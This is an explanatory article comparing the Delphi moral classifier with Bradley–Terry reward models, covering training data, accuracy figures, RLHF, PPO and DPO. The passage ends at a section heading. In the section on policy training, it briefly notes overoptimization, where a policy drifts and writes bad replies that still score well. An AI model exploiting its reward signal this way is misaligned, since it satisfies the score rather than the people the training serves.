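# Moral classifiers such as Delphi and preference-trained reward models: two ways of learning from human moral judgments

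## What is the difference between classifying moral verdicts and learning from preferences?

A machine-learning system can learn from human moral judgments in two forms. One is the verdict, where a person judges a single case on its own, saying "it's rude", "it's okay" or "it's wrong". A model trained to give verdicts on new cases is a moral classifier. The best-known example is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research laboratory, put online in 2021. Users typed in a short description of an act, and Delphi answered with a phrase. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that Delphi answered "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news".

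The other form is the pairwise preference, a record of which of two options a person chose. A reward model is fitted to many such records and gives each option a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write the kind of reply that people tend to choose.

People called annotators supply both kinds of judgment. Some are crowdworkers who pick up short tasks online, and others are contractors whom a company screens and instructs.

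### One act, two questions

Suppose that ten annotators read the description "reading a partner's messages because you suspect an affair". Six say that it is wrong and four say that it is okay. The same ten then compare it with another act, "asking the partner directly", and say which of the two is better. Nine choose asking and one chooses reading the messages. (The numbers are invented, but they are of an ordinary kind.)

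To train a classifier on the verdicts, developers pair each description with the label that annotators gave it, here "wrong" or "okay". The model assigns a probability to each possible label, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the annotators' label slightly more likely next time. After many thousands of descriptions, the model has learned patterns that let it label acts no annotator saw. Developers then test it on labeled cases that they held back from training. Delphi's reported accuracy of 92.8% comes from such a test.

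What the classifier learns from the ten verdicts depends on how the developers combine them before training. If they keep only the majority answer, the case is labeled "wrong", just as it would be if all ten had agreed. If they keep the shares, the label is 60% "wrong" and 40% "okay" (a soft label), and the model learns to predict a split. Either way, the data contain no verdicts on asking the partner directly, so the developers would have to collect those separately.

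A reward model would learn from the nine choices against one. It gives each act a score, and training adjusts the scores until the gap between them predicts that about nine people in ten will prefer asking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that most reward models use, only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same prediction as −3 and −5. The comparison therefore doesn't determine the score at which acts stop being okay and start being wrong.

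The two sets of answers are compatible, but neither determines the other. Only one annotator chose reading the messages over asking, so at least three of the four who called reading them okay must have chosen asking. Presumably they think that reading is permissible but asking is better. If the alternative were "reading the partner's messages and posting them online", all ten annotators would probably choose merely reading them, although six of them call that wrong. Verdicts also omit information, because two acts labelled "wrong" look alike in the data even if everybody thinks one is far worse.

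The same holds for chatbot replies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen reply in a comparison is often merely better than the alternative, rather than correct. A model can still learn from the choice even when every reply is wrong.

A response that gets a higher mark on its own can still lose a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with chatbot replies. Annotators marked single replies from 1 to 7, and in a separate task they chose between pairs of the same replies or called them equal. Across 500 pairs, the marks and the choices disagreed 58% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the conflict. A pair with equal marks and a clear winner counts as a disagreement, the mismatches fell mostly on pairs of similar quality, and even in the choosing task a fourth annotator matched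 the majority of three others only about 63% of the time. But noise does not explain all of the disagreement, because annotators tended to mark denser replies higher when they saw them alone and to favor accuracy when they compared. The experiment did not involve moral acts, and a seven-point scale is finer than "wrong" or "okay", but the result is still a good reason not to assume that verdicts can stand in for preferences, or the reverse.

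### What people judge and what is right

"Six of these ten people call it wrong" is a descriptive claim about what people judge to be right or wrong, while "It is wrong" is a normative claim about what actually is right or wrong. A person can accept the first and reject the second without contradiction, as the four dissenters do.

Both kinds of model learn from descriptive facts about people's judgments and preferences. In the running example, a classifier that answers "wrong" has correctly predicted the majority judgment of its annotators, whether or not that judgment about suspicion and privacy is true. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants, and they released its training data without endorsing the judgments in it as correct. Those judgments came mainly from educated, white US crowdworkers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI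 (2022) give a similar warning about InstructGPT, an early language model trained on preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they write that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own annotators and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

The outputs do not include these warnings. Delphi outputs "it's wrong", where a strictly descriptive answer would be "most of our annotators would call this wrong", and a reader can easily take this as a normative claim. A reward model's score contains no moral words, but developers use it to decide which behavior to strengthen in another system. That decision is normative because it concerns how the system ought to behave, and its main input is a prediction of what some annotators would have chosen.

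### Two different jobs

Delphi and reward models usually judge different things, although the running example gives both the same act. Delphi judges actions, and its verdict is the end product. A reward model usually scores replies to a prompt (the text that a user types in). Few people outside the laboratory see these scores, because they are used to train another model, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The whole procedure, from gathering human choices to training the policy on the scores, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

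The difference in purpose changes what annotators see. For the running example, a realistic piece of preference data would be a user's message, "I think my partner is having an affair, should I read their messages?", with two replies underneath. If both replies recommend talking to the partner, an annotator might choose the warmer one, the shorter one, or the one that does not make up a statistic about infidelity, and the choice would have no bearing on whether reading the messages is wrong. If one reply recommends reading the messages, it might win because it is much better written. In every case, the data records only which reply the annotator chose.

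Much preference data has even less to do with ethics. Among the prompts Ouyang and colleagues used to train their reward model, the largest category was requests to generate text, such as a short story, at 46%. Open questions made up 12% and brainstorming 11%. When annotators evaluated replies in detail, they filled in a form with a dozen items, including a yes-or-no item for "expresses moral judgment". Lambert describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style and of subtle likes and dislikes that are hard to quantify.

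Preference data does have some moral content, though. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Five researchers read 6,501 examples and gave each one a label from a list of human values. Information seeking accounted for 37% of the examples, and wisdom and knowledge for another 31%. The remaining third fell into categories more closely tied to morality, from duty and accountability at just under 10% down to justice and rights at 3%. A single label per example is a coarse measure, since someone who asks whether to report a colleague is both seeking information and raising a moral question. The label also describes what an exchange is about, which may not be why an annotator preferred one reply to the other.

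Anthropic's data also concern morality more than some other preference datasets do. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), they comprise 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, for which crowdworkers coaxed harmful replies out of a model and picked the less harmful of two. Another widely used set, which Stanford researchers built from about 385,000 Reddit questions and comments, covers only helpfulness. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data could predict people's preferences very well and still be a poor guide to right and wrong.

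### Where the two approaches came from

The idea behind moral classifiers goes back to 1951, when the philosopher John Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" that would put a variety of moral cases to a variety of people and look for the pattern in their judgments. Rawls never carried it out. Cognitive scientists tried versions of it in small laboratory studies some fifty years later, and around 2020 language-processing researchers began to collect such judgments from crowdworkers on a large scale. Delphi drew on four of their datasets: Social Chemistry, on everyday situations; ETHICS, on clear-cut moral cases; Moral Stories, a set of short narratives; and Social Bias Frames, on prejudice. The Delphi team converted them to a common format as the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) first described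 the system, and by the following year its public demonstration had received more than four million queries. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later account of Delphi in 2025.

Preference learning in its modern form began with video games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach tasks that people can recognize when they see them but cannot easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The system fitted a reward function to these choices while it trained a policy to score well on it, and about an hour of human time was enough for the backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons and not for numerical scores because people found comparing easier in some domains, and the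 comparisons taught the system just as much. That was a practical choice, and it did not rest on any view about the nature of value. (An earlier system called TAMER, which Lambert counts among the forerunners, had people score an agent's actions directly.)

Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, at first for tasks such as summarizing text, and in 2022 InstructGPT established the procedure that others copied. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank alternative replies. It trained GPT-3 to imitate the sample answers, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and then used the reward model's scores to train the language model further. Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and OpenAI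 said it had used the same methods but collected the data slightly differently. Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 were also trained with RLHF. By 2026, according to Lambert, RLHF was one of several training stages. Another stage rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. AI models now supply many of the comparisons that human annotators used to make, although the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

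## How does Delphi learn to issue moral verdicts?

Delphi began as a general language model, and only the last of its three rounds of training dealt with morality. The first two rounds taught it English and some everyday common sense. In the third, researchers at the Allen Institute trained it on the Norm Bank, from which it learned which acts people call rude, wrong or okay.

### From T5 to Delphi

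The general language model was Google's T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). T5 handles every task by turning one piece of text into another. Delphi works the same way, so it writes its verdicts as text and can answer "it's irresponsible" or "it's considerate" as well as "it's bad".

The Delphi team started from UNICORN, a model that several team members had earlier helped to make by training T5-11B further on RAINBOW, a group of six question sets about common sense. They chose UNICORN because a moral judgment often depends on a fact about the world. Jiang and colleagues give the example of asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, which nobody can judge correctly without knowing that a live current is dangerous. Starting from UNICORN made very little difference, however. A second model that the team trained directly from T5-11B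 equaled Delphi on two of the three main tests and scored 0.2 percentage points lower on the other.

For the last round, the team used 1,388,260 examples from the Norm Bank to train the model, 141,820 to compare versions of it and 140,540 for a final test. They made up to 400,000 small adjustments to the model, each based on 16 examples. Four passes through the training data took about 72 hours on Google's specialized chips.

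A smaller T5 model reached 86.9% accuracy after training on 0.1% of the data (about 1,400 examples), compared with 93.2% after training on all of it. Since a model can hardly learn everyday morality from so few examples, the language model probably already contained much of what Delphi needed, and the first examples mainly taught it what kind of answer to give. Variety also mattered more than quantity. The smaller model reached 87.1% when it trained only on bare descriptions such as "speaking", which make up about 7% of the data, but 89.7% when it trained on a random 1% that also included fuller descriptions such as "speaking loudly in a library".

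### Where the judgments came from

The team built the Norm Bank by rewriting five existing datasets in a common format, without collecting new judgments. Crowdworkers had done quite different tasks for each dataset. In most examples, the input describes an act, and the answer consists of a class and a phrase such as "it's rude". The class is good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual).

Social Chemistry fits this format best. It draws on 104,000 everyday situations from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column, and a collection of short stories. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" about these situations. Each rule joins a judgment, such as "it's rude", to an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". The action became Delphi's input and the judgment became the phrase. The class came from one of a dozen other attributes attached to each rule.

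The other sources needed more work. ETHICS contains short descriptions of what a character did, each with one of two moral labels. It covers clear-cut cases and leaves out divisive ones such as mercy killing. The labels came without phrases, so the Delphi team wrote a list of suitable ones and drew from it. The choice of one negative phrase over another in these examples therefore doesn't reflect what an annotator thought.

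For Moral Stories, crowdworkers received a norm and wrote a short narrative around it, with one action that follows the norm and another that breaks it. The team labeled the actions that follow the norm good and the ones that break it bad. These labels reflect what the writers intended, because nobody had judged the actions after reading them.

The Social Bias Inference Corpus (the dataset behind Social Bias Frames) consists of online posts that annotators had marked for offensiveness, sexual content and stereotypes. The team turned each post into an act of saying or posting it, such as "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women". The act got the label "bad" if the post was offensive or lewd, and "good" otherwise, so a "good" label may mean only that the post is harmless. The phrases again came from a handwritten list. The team included this source to counteract racism and sexism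 that Delphi might learn from its other training data.

The fifth dataset, SCRUPLES, differs from the others because its annotators compared two actions and said which was less ethical.

The team then used templates to make more examples from the existing ones. "Change plans if there's a good reason" also appears as the question "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?", and both forms appear again with the background situation added. Actions from Moral Stories come in six forms, because the character's intention can be added too. The team also varied the grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza", "eat pizza") so that these differences would not affect the verdict. The counts below are from the 2022 version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues.

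| Source | What the crowdworkers did | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Wrote rules of thumb | 1,449,134 | 86.7% |
| Moral Stories | Wrote actions that follow or break a norm | 144,000 | 8.6% |
| SCRUPLES | Chose the less ethical of two actions | 28,296 | 1.7% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Marked posts as offensive or lewd | 28,242 | 1.7% |
| ETHICS | Labeled clear-cut acts | 20,948 | 1.3% |
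| Total | | 1,670,620 | 100% |

Social Chemistry contributes 971,620 descriptions of acts and 477,514 statements for Delphi to accept or reject, which together make up about 87% of the Norm Bank. Its influence extends beyond that share because Moral Stories also took its norms from Social Chemistry. Only 137 crowdworkers took part in Social Chemistry, so Delphi largely predicts what those people would say.

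The figure of 1.7 million also overstates how many separate judgments people made. One rule of thumb can appear six times, in four descriptions and two statements. If every rule appears six times, Social Chemistry contributed about 240,000 rules. The same division for the other sources brings the total for the Norm Bank to about 320,000 separate judgments, or about a fifth of 1.7 million.

### Three kinds of question

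Delphi learned to answer in three modes in a single training run. In free-form mode, the user describes an act or asks about it, and Delphi gives a class and a phrase. The model internally represents the class as 1 (good), 0 (discretionary) or −1 (bad).

In yes/no mode, the input is a moral claim, such as "women cannot be scientists", and the output is agreement or disagreement, such as "no, women can". The training examples for this mode are rules of thumb and their reversals. For example, a partly automatic procedure turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". The correct answer is "yes, it is kind" to the original and "no, it is kind" to the reversal. Many reversals are claims that hardly anyone would make, so this mode ought to be the easiest.

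Relative mode uses the pairs from SCRUPLES. Delphi takes two actions as input and outputs which is more acceptable. The annotators had picked the less ethical action, so the team reversed their answers. In one example, "going to bed earlier than my roommate" is ranked as more acceptable than "not being honest to my parents about university".

The best-known moral classifier also learned from comparisons, but differently from a reward model. Delphi reads both actions together and names one, without scoring either. This design allows it to rank a first action above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, which scores on a single scale would rule out. Jiang and colleagues say that comparing actions is not Delphi's intended use, and they discuss such comparisons only in an appendix. Comparisons made up less than 2% of the training examples, so they probably had little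 effect on the verdicts that made Delphi famous.

### Why the team used cases instead of rules

The Delphi team worked "bottom-up", from judgments on cases, rather than taking a more traditional approach and writing down principles for the machine to apply. They gave two reasons for this choice.

One reason Delphi learns from examples instead of rules is technical. "Lying to protect my loved one's feelings" falls under both a rule against lying and a rule against hurting people one loves, and neither rule specifies which takes priority. Early AI researchers tried to write intelligence down as logical rules, but their systems failed on the variety of real inputs. Systems that learn from examples did much better. In 2022 the Delphi team wrote that people can follow abstract directives and that AI "at least in its current form, cannot". By 2025 they said only that applying abstract rules in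 complicated situations is challenging for AI, which is a much weaker reason to avoid rules.

The other reason is that people disagree about the general principles of morality, so scientists who picked some for a machine would be imposing their own. Jiang and colleagues are again more modest in the 2025 paper. They concede that they could not avoid some value-laden choices, but argue that starting from many people's views on simple cases minimizes those choices.

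The details of the Norm Bank support the modest version. The team decided that an inoffensive post counts as good, that a dataset without divisive cases was a suitable source, and that manners and morals should be treated alike, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between them. As a result, Delphi's moral verdicts include "wrong" for killing a bear, "rude" for mowing the lawn late at night and "dangerous" for throwing a metal ball. A philosopher who thinks etiquette and ethics are separate would have built a different dataset from the same crowdworkers' judgments.

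The team based its theory on Rawls's 1951 procedure. Rawls wanted to find the pattern in people's moral judgments, state it as a set of general principles (he called them "explications"), and extend these to new cases. Delphi also finds a pattern and extends it, on a scale that was impossible in 1951, but it never states any principles. Whatever pattern it finds stays in its 11 billion parameters, where nobody can read it or argue with it. This departs from Rawls in an important way, because people can criticize a stated principle even if they accept every judgment it was drawn from.

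Rawls came to think that judgments on cases were not enough. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can correct common judgments and vice versa. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. The team accepts this view and presents Delphi as only the bottom-up half of this approach, to which others could add principles.

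### What the accuracy figures measure

Delphi's scores vary a good deal from test to test. A useful baseline is a program that always gives the most common answer. The last column of the table shows how many of that program's errors Delphi avoids.

| Test | Commonest answer | Delphi | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form, three classes | 40.6% | 80.4% | 67% |
| Free-form, "good" and "discretionary" merged | 66.1% | 93.5% | 81% |
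| Yes/no | 50.0% | 98.0% | 96% |
| Relative | 51.8% | 77.8% | 54% |

These scores are from the examples the team used to compare models. Delphi's scores on the final test set were within one percentage point of them.

Merging the "good" and "discretionary" classes raises Delphi's free-form score from 80.4% to 93.5%, so about two-thirds of its mistakes on the three-class test were confusions between those two. The team defends the merger by arguing that the boundary is vague, since eating apples, for example, is good but also up to the person. The difference hardly matters for an act like that, but someone who asks about giving a tenth of their income to charity probably knows that it isn't wrong and wants to know whether it is admirable or merely optional. The merged score doesn't measure whether Delphi gets this right.

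The best-known figure, 92.8%, comes from a different procedure. The team asked crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether Delphi's answers to a random sample of 1,000 held-back examples were plausible. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided. Delphi's answers passed 91.2% of the time in free-form mode and 94.3% in yes/no mode, which average to 92.8%. The 2025 paper describes this as the rate at which Delphi matches the crowdworkers' labels. That is not quite the same as plausibility, because a rater might find both "it's okay" and "it's rude" plausible on a case that divides people.

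All these tests draw on the same sources as the training data. To see how Delphi performs on less familiar material, the researchers wrote 259 cases, starting from a simple act and changing the circumstances step by step. For example, ignoring a friend's phone call is "rude", but after a fight with that friend it is "reasonable". Delphi got 88.7% of these cases right. Whenever an added detail made people's judgments harsher or milder, Delphi's verdict moved the same way, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the researchers also counted the size of the shift. These results are the best evidence that Delphi does more than recall similar sentences, although the people who wrote the cases had also built the system.

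In all of these tests, "accurate" means that Delphi's answer matched a label or that other crowdworkers accepted it, not that it was morally correct. If most annotators share a mistaken view, Delphi scores higher by repeating it than by correcting it.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare Delphi to a program that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematical questions. The program would reproduce people's errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. The researchers conclude that Delphi models common moral intuitions but lacks the competence that moral reasoning requires.

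The comparison works well against anyone who treats 92.8% as a score for moral correctness. It is less damaging to the team's stated aim of predicting US participants' judgments, since agreement with participants is the right measure of that. The comparison also assumes a standard independent of people's answers. Mathematics has proofs, but people disagree about whether morality has anything comparable, and a test of agreement cannot settle the question.

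### How other language models compare

The Delphi team compared its model with the general-purpose language models of the time. Without examples to imitate, GPT-3 scored 60.2%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 later scored 79.4% and 79.5%. The comparison was never quite even. These models are also several generations old now, so their scores are of historical interest.

GPT-3's 60.2% is an average of two label-matching scores, whereas Delphi's 92.8% is an average of plausibility ratings. When crowdworkers rated both models the same way, GPT-3 reached 82.8% with 30 examples in its prompt, which reduces Delphi's lead from 33 points to 10. On the 259 handwritten cases, the team reports that Delphi led GPT-3 with 30 examples by 16.1 points. GPT-3 did better with only three examples, reducing the lead to 13.3 points.

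Delphi had also trained on more than a million examples in the Norm Bank's own format. A general model has to guess where the annotators drew the line between "bad" and "discretionary", so some of the gap must be due to unfamiliar labeling conventions. Jiang and colleagues take the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a sign that large-scale training and general alignment do not fully enable a model to predict human moral judgments, and they may be right. GPT-3, given no examples, scored 52.3% on the merged free-form test, worse than the program that always gives the most common answer. This suggests that part of the problem was how the researchers extracted its answers.

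Many similar tests have appeared since. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one have models give verdicts, and 52 compare the answers with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or expert opinions. Only 10 assess whether a verdict is reasonable even if it differs from the reference. Almost all of the 69 use a fixed set of cases, which makes high scores from newer models hard to interpret, because their training data may include a published test and its answers.

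Kilov and colleagues used a different design to test six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took 12 published cases, some of them from Moral Stories, and had the models and 22 members of the public explain which features of each case mattered, how much and why. Then 590 assessors compared the responses in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human responses on any of five questions about quality, although the researchers had picked the best human response to each case. GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the questions. Its largest advantage, in identifying the morally important features, was modest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an assessor would choose its response over the human one about 58% of the time. These results cannot be compared with Delphi's 92.8%, because the assessors were judging explanations, which Delphi does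 not give.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases and hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. Several of the models now did significantly worse than people at picking out the important facts. Delphi was never tested this way. Its inputs are mostly a sentence or less, and a user who types "ignoring a phone call from your parents who abandoned you" has already decided which facts matter to the verdict.

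## How does a reward model turn comparisons into a score?

A reward model takes in more text than Delphi, a whole prompt and reply, but returns only a single number. Developers build one by adding a layer to a language model that can already write replies. The layer converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and reply into the number. These numbers are meaningless until the model is trained on comparisons, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

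### From choices to scores

Bradley and Terry gave each option a positive strength. The chance that someone chooses option A over option B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A over B) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B))

In the running example, nine of ten annotators preferred asking a partner directly to reading the partner's messages. Strengths of 9 and 1 fit these choices exactly, since 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Strengths of 90 and 10 fit just as well, because the fit depends only on their ratio.

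A reward model's score, r, can be any number, positive or negative, so the strength of an option is exp(r), which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength then leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference, usually written σ(r(A) − r(B)). A difference of 0 gives a 50% probability that A is preferred, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The inverse function converts the share of people's choices that favor A back into a score difference. If they choose A nine times in ten, the difference is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2.

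Training finds this gap by trial and error. For each comparison, the training program calculates a penalty called the loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss falls as the model gives the chosen option a higher probability. If the model scores asking and reading equally, the average loss over the ten annotators is 0.69. A gap of 2.2 between the scores reduces it to 0.33. Widening the gap to 4 would slightly reduce the loss for the nine annotators who agree, but it would increase the loss for the one who disagrees by more, raising the average to 0.42.

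If all ten annotators had chosen asking, a wider gap between the scores would always lower the loss, and the best-fitting gap would be infinite. The same problem arises in real datasets, which often record only one choice for each pair. The scores stay reasonable mainly because developers stop training early and because one network scores all the pairs, so opposing choices on similar pairs limit the gap.

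### A classifier of pairs

This procedure is logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no answer. A reward model is therefore also a classifier, though it classifies pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a paper on reward models with an absolute scale, derives the loss by treating the choice as binary classification.

The simplest version shows how it differs from a classifier of verdicts. Suppose that a program describes each act by a list of features, such as how much deception it involves, and adds them up with a weight for each. To predict the verdict "okay", logistic regression uses

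P(okay) = σ(weighted features + b)

where b is a constant that sets the boundary between okay and wrong. To predict a choice between two acts, it subtracts one act's total from the other's. Both totals contain b, so b cancels. The weights survive the subtraction and the boundary doesn't.

Like any classifier, a reward model does best on cases that resemble its training data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following, using labels from another reward model. The model trained on Anthropic's comparisons agreed with those labels 74.0% of the time, the one trained on the Reddit comparisons 78.4%, and the one trained on pairs from the same dataset as the test 82.2%. The researchers attribute the weak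 result for Anthropic's data partly to its emphasis on safety. They did not test how well a model trained on general helpfulness handles questions of harm.

### The missing zero

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 2.2 for asking and 0 for reading predict the same 90% share as scores of 7.2 and 5. Collecting more comparisons can't show which pair of scores is better.

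The score therefore has no zero point, and its sign does not show whether an act is acceptable or wrong. Two wrong acts can have the same scores as two fine ones.

Chatbot comparisons also do not determine how scores for different prompts relate, because annotators nearly always compare replies to the same prompt. The comparisons would fit equally well if the model added 5 to the score of every reply about infidelity and 50 to the score of every reply about taxes. A network that scores replies to all prompts will still produce some difference between the two topics' scores.

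Developers can put a zero point back, but comparisons alone don't determine where it belongs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists one common adjustment, subtracting a running average from the scores. Zero then means "about average for this model", so a bad reply can score above zero if the model's average reply is bad. The ordinal reward model gets its scale from extra labels that mark replies as good, normal or bad, which in effect adds verdicts to the comparisons. The labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. The small gain is unsurprising because these benchmarks mostly test whether a model scores the better reply higher, which it can do perfectly without a cutoff for bad replies.

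### What the formula assumes

The Bradley–Terry model puts every option on a single scale, so two comparisons that share an option determine a third. Suppose that 19 people in 20 would rather someone read a partner's messages than read them and post them online. The odds are 19 to 1, and the odds for asking over reading are 9 to 1. Because score gaps add up, the odds multiply. The model therefore has to predict odds of 171 to 1 for asking over posting, though people's actual choices may differ.

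Preferences may be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that this can happen when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Honesty might decide one comparison and kindness another, but a single score has to represent both. The formula also ignores who is choosing, so it treats disagreement between groups as if everyone had the same preferences and chose slightly inconsistently.

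Another assumption is that a person can always choose. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), Flanigan and Si model someone who holds several priorities at once, such as saving the most people and protecting family. This person may have no settled answer when asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers, and may not care whether it spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If they have to choose, they may answer both questions more or less at random, and a Bradley–Terry model will then record both conflict and indifference as the same small gap in scores. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and related models are exactly the special case in which indecision is only noise. In their simulations, letting people report indecision could also greatly reduce the number of questions needed.

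Flanigan and Si also object that some moral concerns apply to a pattern of decisions rather than to any single one. A chatbot that told wives to respect their husbands' privacy, but never told husbands to respect their wives', would be unfair even if each reply won its own comparison. They prove that comparisons on single cases cannot detect the strongest concerns of this kind at all. Verdicts on single cases, which Delphi learns from, cannot detect them either. Delphi does have an advantage with ties, since an annotator who judges acts separately can call both okay.

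Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the assumptions fail, training finds the closest approximation that the Bradley–Terry formula allows, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the true preferences fitted the formula, and by 6.6 when they did not. The scores were about as close to their best possible values in both cases, so the extra error came from the formula, not from a shortage of data.

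The weighting can decide which option ranks first. Suppose two-thirds of people choose A over B, two-thirds choose B over C, and two-thirds choose C over A. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If people's preferences stay the same but the developers happen to collect three times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last, although most people prefer C to A and B to C. The scores alone would not reveal this problem, so developers would have to check the original choices to find it.

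It is unclear how often this matters for moral judgments, because Pukdee and colleagues created their violation artificially and Flanigan and Si's evidence on learning comes from simulations. A mild violation may do little harm if developers only want to know which of two replies most people would prefer. It is more serious if they treat the gap between two scores as measuring how much better one act is than another, because it does so only if the formula is right.

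### How the score trains a policy

The policy starts as a copy of a language model that has already learned to write replies. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains it to earn high scores. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt and y the reply, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes that reply, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty preserves some variety in the replies. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable, since a policy that drifts too far can produce bad replies that score well, a problem called overoptimization.

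Raheja and Pochhi's survey gives an exact solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(r / β), then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to advise the suspicious user to ask their partner or to read the messages, and asking scores 2.2 higher. With β at 1, the best policy recommends asking nine times as often as reading, the same ratio as in the annotators' choices. With β at 0.5, the ratio is 81 to 1.

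Developers often set β much lower. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 0.05 for most of its training runs, which makes the ideal ratio about 12 billion billion to one. Training normally stops well short of that ratio, but it still moves the policy toward the majority's answer. A reward model can represent a minority of one in ten quite accurately, and the policy trained with it may still almost never give that minority's answer.

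The lack of a fixed zero does not matter at this stage. Adding 5 to every score multiplies every reply's weight by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. Reward models can therefore serve their main purpose without a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable replies. For the same reason, though, the method cannot detect when all the available replies are bad, and simply makes the least bad one more common.

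### Training without a separate reward model

The same solution leads to a shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. If the best policy follows from the scores, the scores must also follow from the best policy. Rearranging the solution gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

A reply's score is then a measure of how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula makes the prompt term cancel, just as an added 5 would, and the loss becomes

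loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

Every term in this expression is a probability that a language model can calculate for a given reply. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, without fitting a reward model or generating new replies. This method still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumptions, but the score now comes from the policy's own probabilities.

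DPO is simpler and usually takes less compute, but it learns only from the replies in its dataset, whereas a reward model can score whatever the policy writes during training. Raheja and Pochhi report that DPO therefore needs data covering a much wider range of possible replies. DPO also tends to overfit when annotators' choices are unanimous, because training then pushes the gap between the preferred and rejected replies' scores toward infinity. One variant addresses this by training toward a fixed gap.

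Another variant, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, replaces comparisons with single replies that people have marked good or bad. Developers can therefore already train a policy on verdicts without collecting preferences.

Malik and colleagues compared PPO with DPO using one starting model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests of general ability. DPO raised the average to 60.3, and the best PPO run did slightly better. For many purposes, the choice between them seems mostly practical. But separate reward models are still widely used. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Diffusion Reward Models* that programs can check answers in mathematics and code, but that training for general conversation has no such check and still depends on learned rewards.

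### How researchers test reward models

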